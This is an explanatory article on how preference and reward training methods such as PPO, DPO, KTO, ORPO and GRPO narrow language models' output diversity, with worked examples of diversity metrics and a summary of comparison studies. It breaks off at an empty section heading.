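# Output diversity in comparisons of preference and reward training methods for language models

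## What is being compared, and what is output diversity?

Output diversity is the degree to which a language model's answers differ from one another, whether to the same prompt or across many prompts. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, often on human or automated judgments of which answers are better. This further training has made output diversity a concern. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes it as standard and lists earlier findings that it narrows the range of answers a model gives.

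There are several methods of preference training, and researchers mostly rank them by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to some other answer. A few comparisons are broader. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares four of the methods on diversity as well as factuality, safety, conciseness and proactivity.

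### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Nobody could write that distribution out. A user reads one sample from it, which the software draws token by token, and a second sample from the same prompt may diverge from the first at any point.

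Temperature, $T$, controls how closely sampling keeps to the likeliest tokens. The software divides each token's score $s_i$ by $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

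Temperature can be changed each time a model is used, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work by Verine and colleagues for the claim that changing it does not recover the variety that training has removed. Part of the difficulty is that a higher temperature makes the probabilities of the possible tokens more even at every step, which raises the chance of a broken sentence as well as a new plot.

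### The training methods

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what post-training changes with two models' responses to the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then runs on through governors, an executive order and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training is meant to narrow the output distribution somewhat, because a base model's distribution includes a lot of this run-on text.

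Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each successive token in them, and it needs prompts with good answers but no judgments. Its loss does not directly lower the probability of bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, and the rejected answers also became more probable.

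A reward model is a scorer: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). Training usually fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters.

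Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. It draws N answers from the SFT model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the SFT model's weights. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used N = 16. They note that the method is generally not used in practice because every request requires extra computation.

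Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the preference for high scores into the weights. The model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes answers that beat expectation more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on the size of each step. A further component, the value function, supplies the expectation. The quantity to maximise is

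$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty, which are that it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and that it should preserve diversity by stopping the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Many papers use RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to mean the whole pipeline of SFT, reward model and PPO.

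Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value function. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, 64 in that work, and measures each answer's reward against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$. The KL penalty remains, as a term in the loss. The rewards can come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Lambert treats training on such checks as a separate stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

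Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO, whose optimum has a closed form, and use that form to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. What is left is a classification loss on preference pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

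Minimising it raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is named after the psychologists whose theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for data in which each answer is labelled only as desirable or undesirable, without a paired answer for comparison. The loss pushes desirable answers above a moving baseline and undesirable ones below it, again relative to a reference model. It has less effect on answers already far from the baseline. A variant without the reference model also worked, though less well.

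Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does everything in one stage. Hong and colleagues take the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer and add a term, with weight $\lambda$, that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

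It needs preference pairs but no reference model, and it can start from the base model with no SFT stage before it.

PPO and GRPO are online methods, since they learn from answers the current model has just produced. The standard forms of DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline and learn from a fixed set of judged answers.

| Method | Data it needs | Source of the answers | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
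| SFT | Prompts with example answers | Fixed set | No |
| Best-of-N | Prompts and a reward model | Sampled at the time of use, no training | No |
| PPO | Prompts and a reward model | Online | Yes |
| GRPO | Prompts and a reward model or automatic check | Online | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Offline | Yes |
| KTO | Single answers with a good/bad label | Offline | Yes, by default |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | Offline | No |

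Researchers sometimes use the names of these methods loosely. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for instance, ran a version of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one, and acknowledged that calling it PPO was somewhat imprecise.

### Win rate

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so most papers use a language model as the judge. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt, a reference answer and the tested model's answer, and asked it which answer was better. The tested model's win rate is the percentage of these comparisons it wins. The same procedure can compare two models directly by replacing the reference answer with the second model's answer.

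Judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, shuffled the answers in each pair before passing them to their judge, GPT-5-nano. They also checked the judge against people on question answering, with 60 items and three annotators in each of two subject areas. The judge agreed with the humans 62 to 80% of the time, compared with 69 to 77% agreement among the humans. This small check on one task suggests that the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with one another.

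A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared model outputs with the answers that would have served as SFT targets, many of them human-written, which made even a 50% win rate hard to reach. Hong and colleagues used a trained reward model as the judge for some of their comparisons. An 80% win rate in one paper and a 60% win rate in another may therefore be weak evidence that the first method is stronger.

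Whatever the judge, the calculation has the same form. Write $w(x, y)$ for the probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to its opponent on prompt $x$. The win rate then estimates

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[w(x, y)\big]$$

Each answer enters this average alone. No term compares one of the model's answers with another of its answers.

### Per-input and across-input diversity

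Two models can therefore have the same win rate but behave quite differently. Suppose a user asks each model ten times for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. The first writes ten different plots, including a shipwreck, a haunting and a smuggler's bargain. The second writes about the same stranded sailor ten times, with small changes in wording. A judge compares every story with a reference story, and each model wins eight of its ten comparisons.

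A standard evaluation would take one story from each model. Each story has an 80% chance of winning, so the evaluation gives no reason to prefer either model. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only measure the tie more precisely. Judging all ten stories individually would not help either, because the average would still be 80%. Telling the models apart requires comparing stories from the same model with each other.

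Kirk and colleagues formalise two ways of doing so. Let $D$ be any function that takes a set of answers and returns a score for how varied the set is; it might count distinct word sequences, measure distances in meaning, or look for contradictions. For each of $N$ prompts, sample $K$ answers and call the set $O_i$. Per-input diversity is the average of $D$ over these sets:

$$\mathrm{PerInput}_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

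Across-input diversity takes the first answer from each set and applies $D$ once to the resulting collection of $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{AcrossInput}_D(\pi) = D\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} O_i[1]\right)$$

Kirk and colleagues used $K = 16$ and $N = 500$ at temperature 1, for a total of 8,000 answers per model. Karouzos and colleagues used the same values for their per-input measurements.

For the lighthouse stories, we can define a crude $D$ as the number of distinct plots divided by the number of stories. The first model scores 10/10, or 1.0, and the second scores 1/10, or 0.1.

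A model can also score high on one measure and low on the other. If the test is extended to 100 story prompts and the second model has a different fixed plot for each, its per-input diversity is still 0.1, but its across-input diversity is 1.0. A third model that used the same ten plots for every prompt would score 1.0 per input and at most 0.1 across inputs. A person who asked it for several versions of one story would be content, but a teacher reading stories by a hundred pupils who had all used it would soon notice the repetition. Across-input scores need careful interpretation because different prompts call for different answers, so even a model that never varies its reply to a given prompt will show some diversity on this measure.

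Neither measure takes quality into account. A model that produced random words would score very well on many choices of $D$ but lose nearly every comparison, so a diversity score can only supplement a win rate.

### Who needs variety

Output diversity matters to writers and to anyone who asks for several options, such as names for a shop or routes through a city, and wants them to be different. Kirk and colleagues mention story generation, scientific research and red teaming. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and it needs varied attacks because repeating the same one finds only one weakness.

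Systems that sample many solutions and keep the best depend on variety more directly. If all sixteen candidates in best-of-16 are the same, the result is no better than a single sample. GRPO also depends on variety during training. If all the answers to a prompt are identical, they receive identical rewards, so every reward equals the group's mean and the numerator of $A_i$ is zero for the whole group. The prompt then contributes no reward signal to that update.

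Questions on which people disagree are harder. If 60% of a population holds one view and 40% another, a model that always states the first misrepresents the population, even if a judge rates each answer highly. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* cites a result by Slocum and colleagues (2025) that preference training with a KL penalty can amplify dominant preferences in this way. But answers should not always vary just because people disagree. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not state it as fact in half of its replies.

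## How is diversity put into a number?

Per-input and across-input diversity leave the function $D$ open. Researchers have filled it in with rules that count words, compare meanings or look for contradictions, and two such rules can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Suppose someone asks a model four times what to do on a rainy Sunday, and it answers:

- Read a good book.
- Curl up with a novel.
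- Lose yourself in some fiction.
- Spend the afternoon reading stories.

These answers, the "reading set", share almost no words but give the same advice. A second model produces "Go to the museum", "Go to the pool", "Go to the cinema" and "Go to the market". This "outing set" repeats most of its words but suggests four different places.

### Lexical metrics

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest lexical metric, distinct-n, pools all the answers in a set and compares the number of different n-grams with the total:

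$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the set}}$$

The score runs from near 0, when the same n-gram keeps recurring, to 1, when no n-gram recurs. The reading set has 19 words, 18 of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.95. The outing set has 16 words, 7 of them different, which gives 0.44. For pairs of consecutive words, the reading set scores 1.0 and the outing set scores 0.5. Yet anyone who wanted ideas for Sunday would rank the outing set higher.

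Distinct-n also penalises length. Every extra word adds to the total, but only a new word adds to the number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) that psychologists had already met this problem in studies of children's speech, where the ratio of different words to total words falls as a child talks more. A training method that made answers longer would therefore appear to reduce diversity even if it did not change the model's choice of words.

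Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different tokens, $N$, by the number that random drawing would produce. Imagine $C$ draws from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely tokens. A particular token misses one draw with probability $(V-1)/V$, and it misses all $C$ draws with that probability raised to the power $C$. Adding up the chances that each token appears at least once gives the expected number of different tokens, which is the denominator:

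$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Liu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens in their simulations. If every token were drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of that size, sixteen answers of 60 tokens each would contain about 945 different tokens out of 960, and sixteen answers of 600 tokens each would contain about 8,240 out of 9,600. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.98 to 0.86 even though the tokens came from the same source, while EAD would be about 1 in both cases. EAD's correction barely changes the scores of very short texts, and the reading set still scores 0.95.

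Real words are not equally likely, but Liu and colleagues assumed that the count from real text would grow with length in roughly the same way as the count from even draws. That worked for film subtitles, but on Twitter data EAD still fell as texts got longer, so they recommend checking its behaviour on the training data first. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAD as length-independent, which is too strong, given the Twitter result. EAD can also exceed 1, because a set in which no token recurs has more distinct tokens than even draws would be expected to produce. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* averages EAD over n-grams of one to five tokens and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1.

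Another weakness of EAD is that it pools the answers, so a repeated word lowers the score equally whether it recurs within one answer or across several. Sixteen quite different answers can therefore score badly if each repeats itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a fully trained one, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The paper's explanation is that the trained models use varied wording to express the same content, but EAD's penalty for repetition within answers may also contribute.

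Self-BLEU compares whole answers with one another instead of pooling them. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams, usually up to four words long, also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU takes each of the $K$ answers $o_i$ in turn and uses the model's other answers as the reference:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{BLEU}\big(o_i, \{o_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

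Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means low diversity. No pair of consecutive words recurs in the reading set, so its self-BLEU is 0 and it again looks as varied as possible. Computation time grows with the square of the number of answers, which makes the metric slow on large sets. Kirk and colleagues note that earlier reports of lost diversity after RLHF relied on self-BLEU, and they added other metrics partly for that reason.

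### Semantic metrics

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model. It converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, gave a general recipe for turning any such similarity score into a diversity score: average it over all pairs of answers and reverse the sign. With Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model, and vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$, this becomes

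$$D_{\mathrm{SBERT}} = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

A score of 0 means all the answers have the same embedding, and a score of 1 means they are unrelated on average. The score can go slightly above 1 because cosines can be negative, but for sixteen answers it cannot exceed 1.07.

The exact similarities depend on the embedding model, so this example uses round numbers for the Sunday answers. If every pair in the reading set has a cosine similarity of 0.8 and every pair in the outing set has one of 0.4, their semantic diversities are 0.2 and 0.6, so the outing set now scores higher.

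The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. Put the cosines into a $K \times K$ table with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix add up to 1, and they describe how the set divides among independent directions of meaning. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

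$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Four identical answers have eigenvalues of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 1. Four answers at right angles to one another have four eigenvalues of 0.25, which gives a score of 4. The reading set has one eigenvalue of 0.85 and three of 0.05, and scores 1.80. The outing set has one eigenvalue of 0.55 and three of 0.15, and scores 3.26.

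| Metric | Reading set | Outing set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sentence-BERT diversity | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Vendi score (maximum 4) | 1.80 | 3.26 |

A person would count four suggestions in the outing set, but the Vendi score is lower because all four sentences are about going somewhere, so their embedding vectors are not at right angles. Answers to a single prompt nearly always share a topic, which keeps the score well below its maximum. In the Olmo 3 comparison, the base model's highest Vendi score was 6.9 out of a possible 16, on creative writing. This score and the paper's semantic diversity measure use the same Sentence-BERT similarities, so the paper cautions against treating agreement between them as independent confirmation.

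However, the two metrics respond differently to a loss of variety. Suppose that sixteen answers include only a few different ones, each repeated equally often, and that copies have a cosine similarity of 1 while different answers have a cosine similarity of 0.

| Different answers among sixteen | Sentence-BERT diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
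| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

A method that cut the number of different answers from 16 to 8 would lower Sentence-BERT diversity by only 0.07, while a cut from 2 to 1 would lower it by 0.53. Two varied models with similar scores may therefore differ greatly in how many answers they can give.

Another approach is to count equivalence classes, as the benchmark NoveltyBench (2025) does. A person or a classifier groups answers that amount to the same thing, and the score is the number of groups, from 1 to $K$. If answers are equivalent when they recommend the same activity, the reading set scores 1 and the outing set scores 4, as a reader would expect. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) describes a version for programming in which Lee and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judge whether two programs used the same algorithm.

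The count depends on how similar two answers must be for the classifier to put them in the same class. A stricter rule might separate the novel from the short stories and give the reading set a score of 2. The classifier may also match answer A with B, and B with C, but not A with C, and then the number of classes depends on how the software resolves the conflict. The count also ignores frequency. Fifteen copies of one answer and one copy of another make two classes, as do eight copies of each. If the two answers are unrelated, the Vendi score is 1.26 in the first case and 2 in the second.

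### Logical diversity

An embedding largely reflects what a text is about, so "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" may lie close together. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A trained classifier gives a probability for each possibility, and NLI diversity, which goes back to Stasaski and Hearst (2022), uses these probabilities to measure disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* defines it as

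$$D_{\mathrm{NLI}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{entail}) - p(\text{contradict})\big]$$

where the average covers all pairs of answers, in both orders. If every answer entails every other, the score is 0. If the answers have no bearing on one another, both probabilities are close to zero and the score is about 1. It can rise above 1 only if contradiction is more probable than entailment on average, so a value above 1 means net contradiction. For example, average probabilities of 0.1 for entailment and 0.5 for contradiction give a score of 1.4. The maximum is 2, when all the answers contradict one another.

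Values near 1 are hard to interpret. If eight of sixteen answers are a flat yes and the other eight a flat no, 56 of the 120 possible pairs agree and 64 conflict, so the score is $1 + 8/120$, or 1.07. An even split gives the highest score possible for sixteen answers divided between two opposed positions, yet sixteen unrelated remarks would score almost the same, at 1.00. A high score may not be desirable, either. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, one trained Olmo 3 model stayed above 1, but the paper's analysis could not distinguish a range of stances from mere self-contradiction.

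Papers also compute NLI diversity in different ways. Kirk and colleagues describe a metric that rises with the number of contradictions and falls with the number of entailments. They give the classifier sentences sampled from the answers because it was trained on single sentences. The Olmo 3 comparison instead pairs sentences by position, first with first and second with second, so two essays that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated. Papers also label the metric differently, and *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) lists NLI-based metrics as semantic. NLI scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same procedure.

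### Code

NLI classifiers cannot do anything useful with programs, but programs have a structure that software can compare exactly. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which a loop, for example, is a node and the statements inside it are branches. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows a method from Shypula and colleagues (2025). It collects every subtree up to height 4 from each program, counting repeats, and compares two collections $S_i$ and $S_j$:

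$$D_{\mathrm{tree}} = 1 - \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

The score is 0 for two programs with identical collections of subtrees and 1 for two with no subtree in common. The diversity of a set is the average score over its pairs. The paper scores only programs that pass their tests, an example of quality-filtered diversity, which counts variety only among answers that are correct or pass a quality threshold.

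Replacing one kind of loop with another changes the tree without changing the algorithm, so tree distance can overstate variety, as distinct-n does for prose. One trained Olmo 3 model's correct solutions to a standard set of programming tasks had a tree distance of 0.53 but a semantic diversity of 0.13 under an embedding model built for code. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the variation was in how the model wrote the programs. Narula and colleagues (2026) tried to capture the algorithm more closely by writing tree patterns for it by hand, but Jangra and Muresan note that this limited them to 11 tasks.

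To get a metric that would work on thousands of problems, Jangra and Muresan trained a code embedding model on 14,195 pairs of solutions that language models had already compared. They calculated the Vendi score from the similarities it produced and interpreted the score as the number of distinct algorithms. Human solutions to their test problems averaged 14.27, while the most varied of 24 language models reached 4.84 with fifty attempts at each problem.

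The gap is large, but the metric behind it is rough, so a figure of 14.27 algorithms is less exact than it looks. Jangra and Muresan checked the metric against the combined verdict of six language models and obtained an AUC of 0.727. This is the chance that the metric scores a pair of different programs as more different than a pair of similar ones, and guessing would give 0.5. Their procedure for choosing pairs of algorithmically different human solutions also seems imprecise. It selected 7,623 pairs, but in 675 of them a language model gave both programs the same labels for general approach, techniques and data structures.

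### Do the scores agree with people?

Tevet and Berant were apparently the first to test diversity metrics systematically. They reasoned that a good metric should track a setting known to control diversity, and measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The setting was a language model's sampling temperature in one test and an instruction to crowdworkers in the other. The crowdworkers wrote sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, and used varied wording in both cases.

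One question in Tevet and Berant's experiments was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" A low-diversity set gave five versions of "not much", such as that it was dull or uneventful. A high-diversity set included "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and a demand to know why the person cared. Human ratings clearly separated the two kinds of set, but distinct-n did not. Across the experiments, n-gram metrics tracked temperature well but measured content diversity poorly. Embedding-based metrics did better on content, though people still outperformed every automatic metric by a wide margin. Tevet and Berant also concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a model's answers and has little effect on their content.

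Some papers overstate how much this result supports later work. Tevet and Berant found that distinct n-grams failed to track content, and they did not test NLI diversity. Kirk and colleagues include both among their three metrics, yet write that Tevet and Berant had shown all three to align well with human evaluations.

Human ratings of diversity are also flawed. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave a set of answers a lower diversity score if the answers were poor, and that they struggled to rate more than ten answers at a time. Most of the comparisons of training methods described so far use sixteen. Raters also had trouble judging form and content separately.

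Liu and colleagues tested EAD on ten dialogue systems. Crowdworkers rated groups of 15 responses, and the researchers discarded workers whose scores correlated too weakly with the average. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the remaining ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles, it was 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for distinct-1, a negligible difference with only ten systems. The test does support correcting for length. Two of the systems had the same distinct-1 score on the everyday conversations, and both EAD and the human raters gave the higher score to the one with longer responses.

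The most extensive recent test, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), does not use human judgments. The paper sorts 21 embedding-based measures into four families by whether they average distances, measure the space the texts occupy, describe the distribution of the embeddings, or build a graph from them. It then splits diversity into three components: how many categories a dataset contains (variety), how evenly its items are spread over them (balance), and how far apart the categories are (disparity). An equivalence-class count measures only variety, while the Vendi score responds to all three.

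For each component, they built series of five datasets in which only that component changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Each dataset had 10,000 items, either artificial points or sentences from Wikipedia. Six measures had rank correlations of at least 0.9 on every component of the artificial data, but none did so on the Wikipedia sentences. Graph entropy, which measures how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread, had the best average on the Wikipedia sentences, at 0.88. The Vendi score averaged 0.77.

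Mean pairwise distance, the same calculation as Sentence-BERT diversity, did much worse. Its average correlation was roughly half as high on the Wikipedia sentences as on the artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise researchers not to use it. The earlier table suggests one reason, which is that once a set contains many different answers, adding more barely changes the average distance, so a little noise can put two datasets in the wrong order.

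The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance measured variety and balance poorly with one model, measured both reasonably well with another, and measured only balance well with a third. A model trained to recognise writing style could not detect semantic diversity at all.

It is unclear how far Su and colleagues' results apply to comparisons of training methods. Ten thousand sentences on dozens of topics are very different from sixteen answers to one prompt, and they did not test paragraphs or longer texts. About 18% of the sentences they checked by hand had no clear connection to their assigned topic, although this share was similar at every level of diversity. Their results are a reason to distrust small differences in Sentence-BERT diversity, especially between models that are both fairly varied, but a fall from 0.54 to 0.20 is much harder to dismiss.

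### Which answers are missing

All of these metrics compare a model's answers only with one another. Suppose that people hold three views on a question. One model splits its answers evenly between the first and second views, and another splits them evenly between the first and third. If the views are equally far apart, the two models have the same Sentence-BERT diversity, Vendi score and number of equivalence classes, so none of these scores can be used to tell which view a model has dropped.

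*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* acknowledges that its metrics can detect when a model's answers have narrowed but cannot identify which perspectives were lost. A model could score high while omitting whole viewpoints. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) uses "erasure" for one harmful case, in which a model's answers converge on majority groups and leave minorities out. Such a model might still have a fairly high diversity score if it wrote about a wide variety of people from the majority.

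A researcher has to know which answers to look for before they can tell that one is missing. Jangra and Muresan test for missing approaches in code with a separate coverage score. They choose two human solutions to each problem and check whether a model's programs include a match for both. The test is lenient, since a single shared label counts as a match, but it can show that a particular approach is absent. The equivalent for opinions is to compare the model's answers with a target distribution, such as the views of a population.

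## What do side-by-side tests of the methods find?

To isolate a training method's effect on diversity, researchers would ideally start every method from the same checkpoint, train on the same data and generate answers at the same temperature, with the SFT model as the baseline. Three comparisons come reasonably close. Kirk and colleagues tested PPO and best-of-N, Janiak and colleagues added DPO, KTO and ORPO, and Karouzos and colleagues added GRPO and also varied the training data. Their results conflict on which methods reduce diversity and by how much.

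### PPO and best-of-16 against SFT

Kirk and colleagues ran the earliest of the three comparisons, using LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in early 2023. For summarisation, they trained it on the TL;DR dataset, which contains about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and used PPO with β = 0.05 to train the SFT model against that reward model. Best-of-16 used the same reward model. For instruction following, they used already trained models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework by Dubois and colleagues (2023) that also builds on LLaMA-7B.

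With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 had the highest win rate on summaries, followed by PPO and then SFT. The order was the same on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the models had not seen in training. On instruction following, PPO came first and best-of-16 second. The size of PPO's advantage over SFT is less certain. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's summary 8% of the time, but human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

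PPO's summaries were much less diverse than SFT's. Sixteen PPO summaries of the same post scored far lower on both EAD and Sentence-BERT diversity than sixteen SFT summaries did, while NLI diversity showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues published the LLaMA-7B scores as charts. They gave exact figures for OPT, an older family of Meta models, which they trained in the same way at five sizes on three different halves of the TL;DR data. These are the averages over the three halves:

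| OPT model size | Per-input EAD: SFT | Per-input EAD: PPO | Per-input Sentence-BERT: SFT | Per-input Sentence-BERT: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 0.06, because only one n-gram in sixteen would be new. The largest PPO model scored 0.07, so it gave almost the same summary every time.

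Across different posts, the picture changes. For LLaMA-7B, the PPO model's across-input diversity was only slightly below the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless regard this small gap as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style of text whatever the prompt. The OPT results support them only in part:

| OPT model size | Across-input Sentence-BERT: SFT | PPO | Best-of-N |
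|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 350 million | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

At the largest model size, the PPO and SFT models no longer differed in how much their summaries varied from post to post. The PPO model's summaries of any one post were nearly identical, but someone who asked for only one summary of each post would not have noticed.

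Comparing PPO with best-of-N helps to show whether PPO's loss of diversity comes from the reward model or from the optimisation. Both methods use the same reward model, but only PPO changes the language model's weights. If the reward model were the whole cause, best-of-N should lose diversity too. For LLaMA-7B, best-of-16's across-input diversity was about the same as SFT's or higher, on both EAD and Sentence-BERT. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model cannot fully explain PPO's loss, which suggests that the optimisation contributes.

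Relying on across-input diversity weakens this argument, because PPO reduced that diversity only a little and the OPT best-of-N scores were slightly below SFT's at every model size. PPO reduced per-input diversity much more, but Kirk and colleagues reported no per-input scores for best-of-N. Measuring them would have taken a lot of computation, because each of the sixteen answers to a prompt would itself be the best of sixteen samples, for a total of 256 samples per prompt and 128,000 for 500 prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the reward model's preferences contribute to the similarity of answers to one prompt.

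Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover diversity by changing the KL penalty. They trained summarisation models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. A higher penalty generally lowered the win rate, as expected, but it also lowered per-input diversity.

They report diversity results only for summarisation. In early tests of the instruction-following models, they saw no meaningful differences and did not pursue the question. They suspected the metrics were at fault, because these suit short answers and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. It was also possible that PPO had affected diversity less on that task, and the next comparison gives this explanation some support.

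### Four preference methods on five measures

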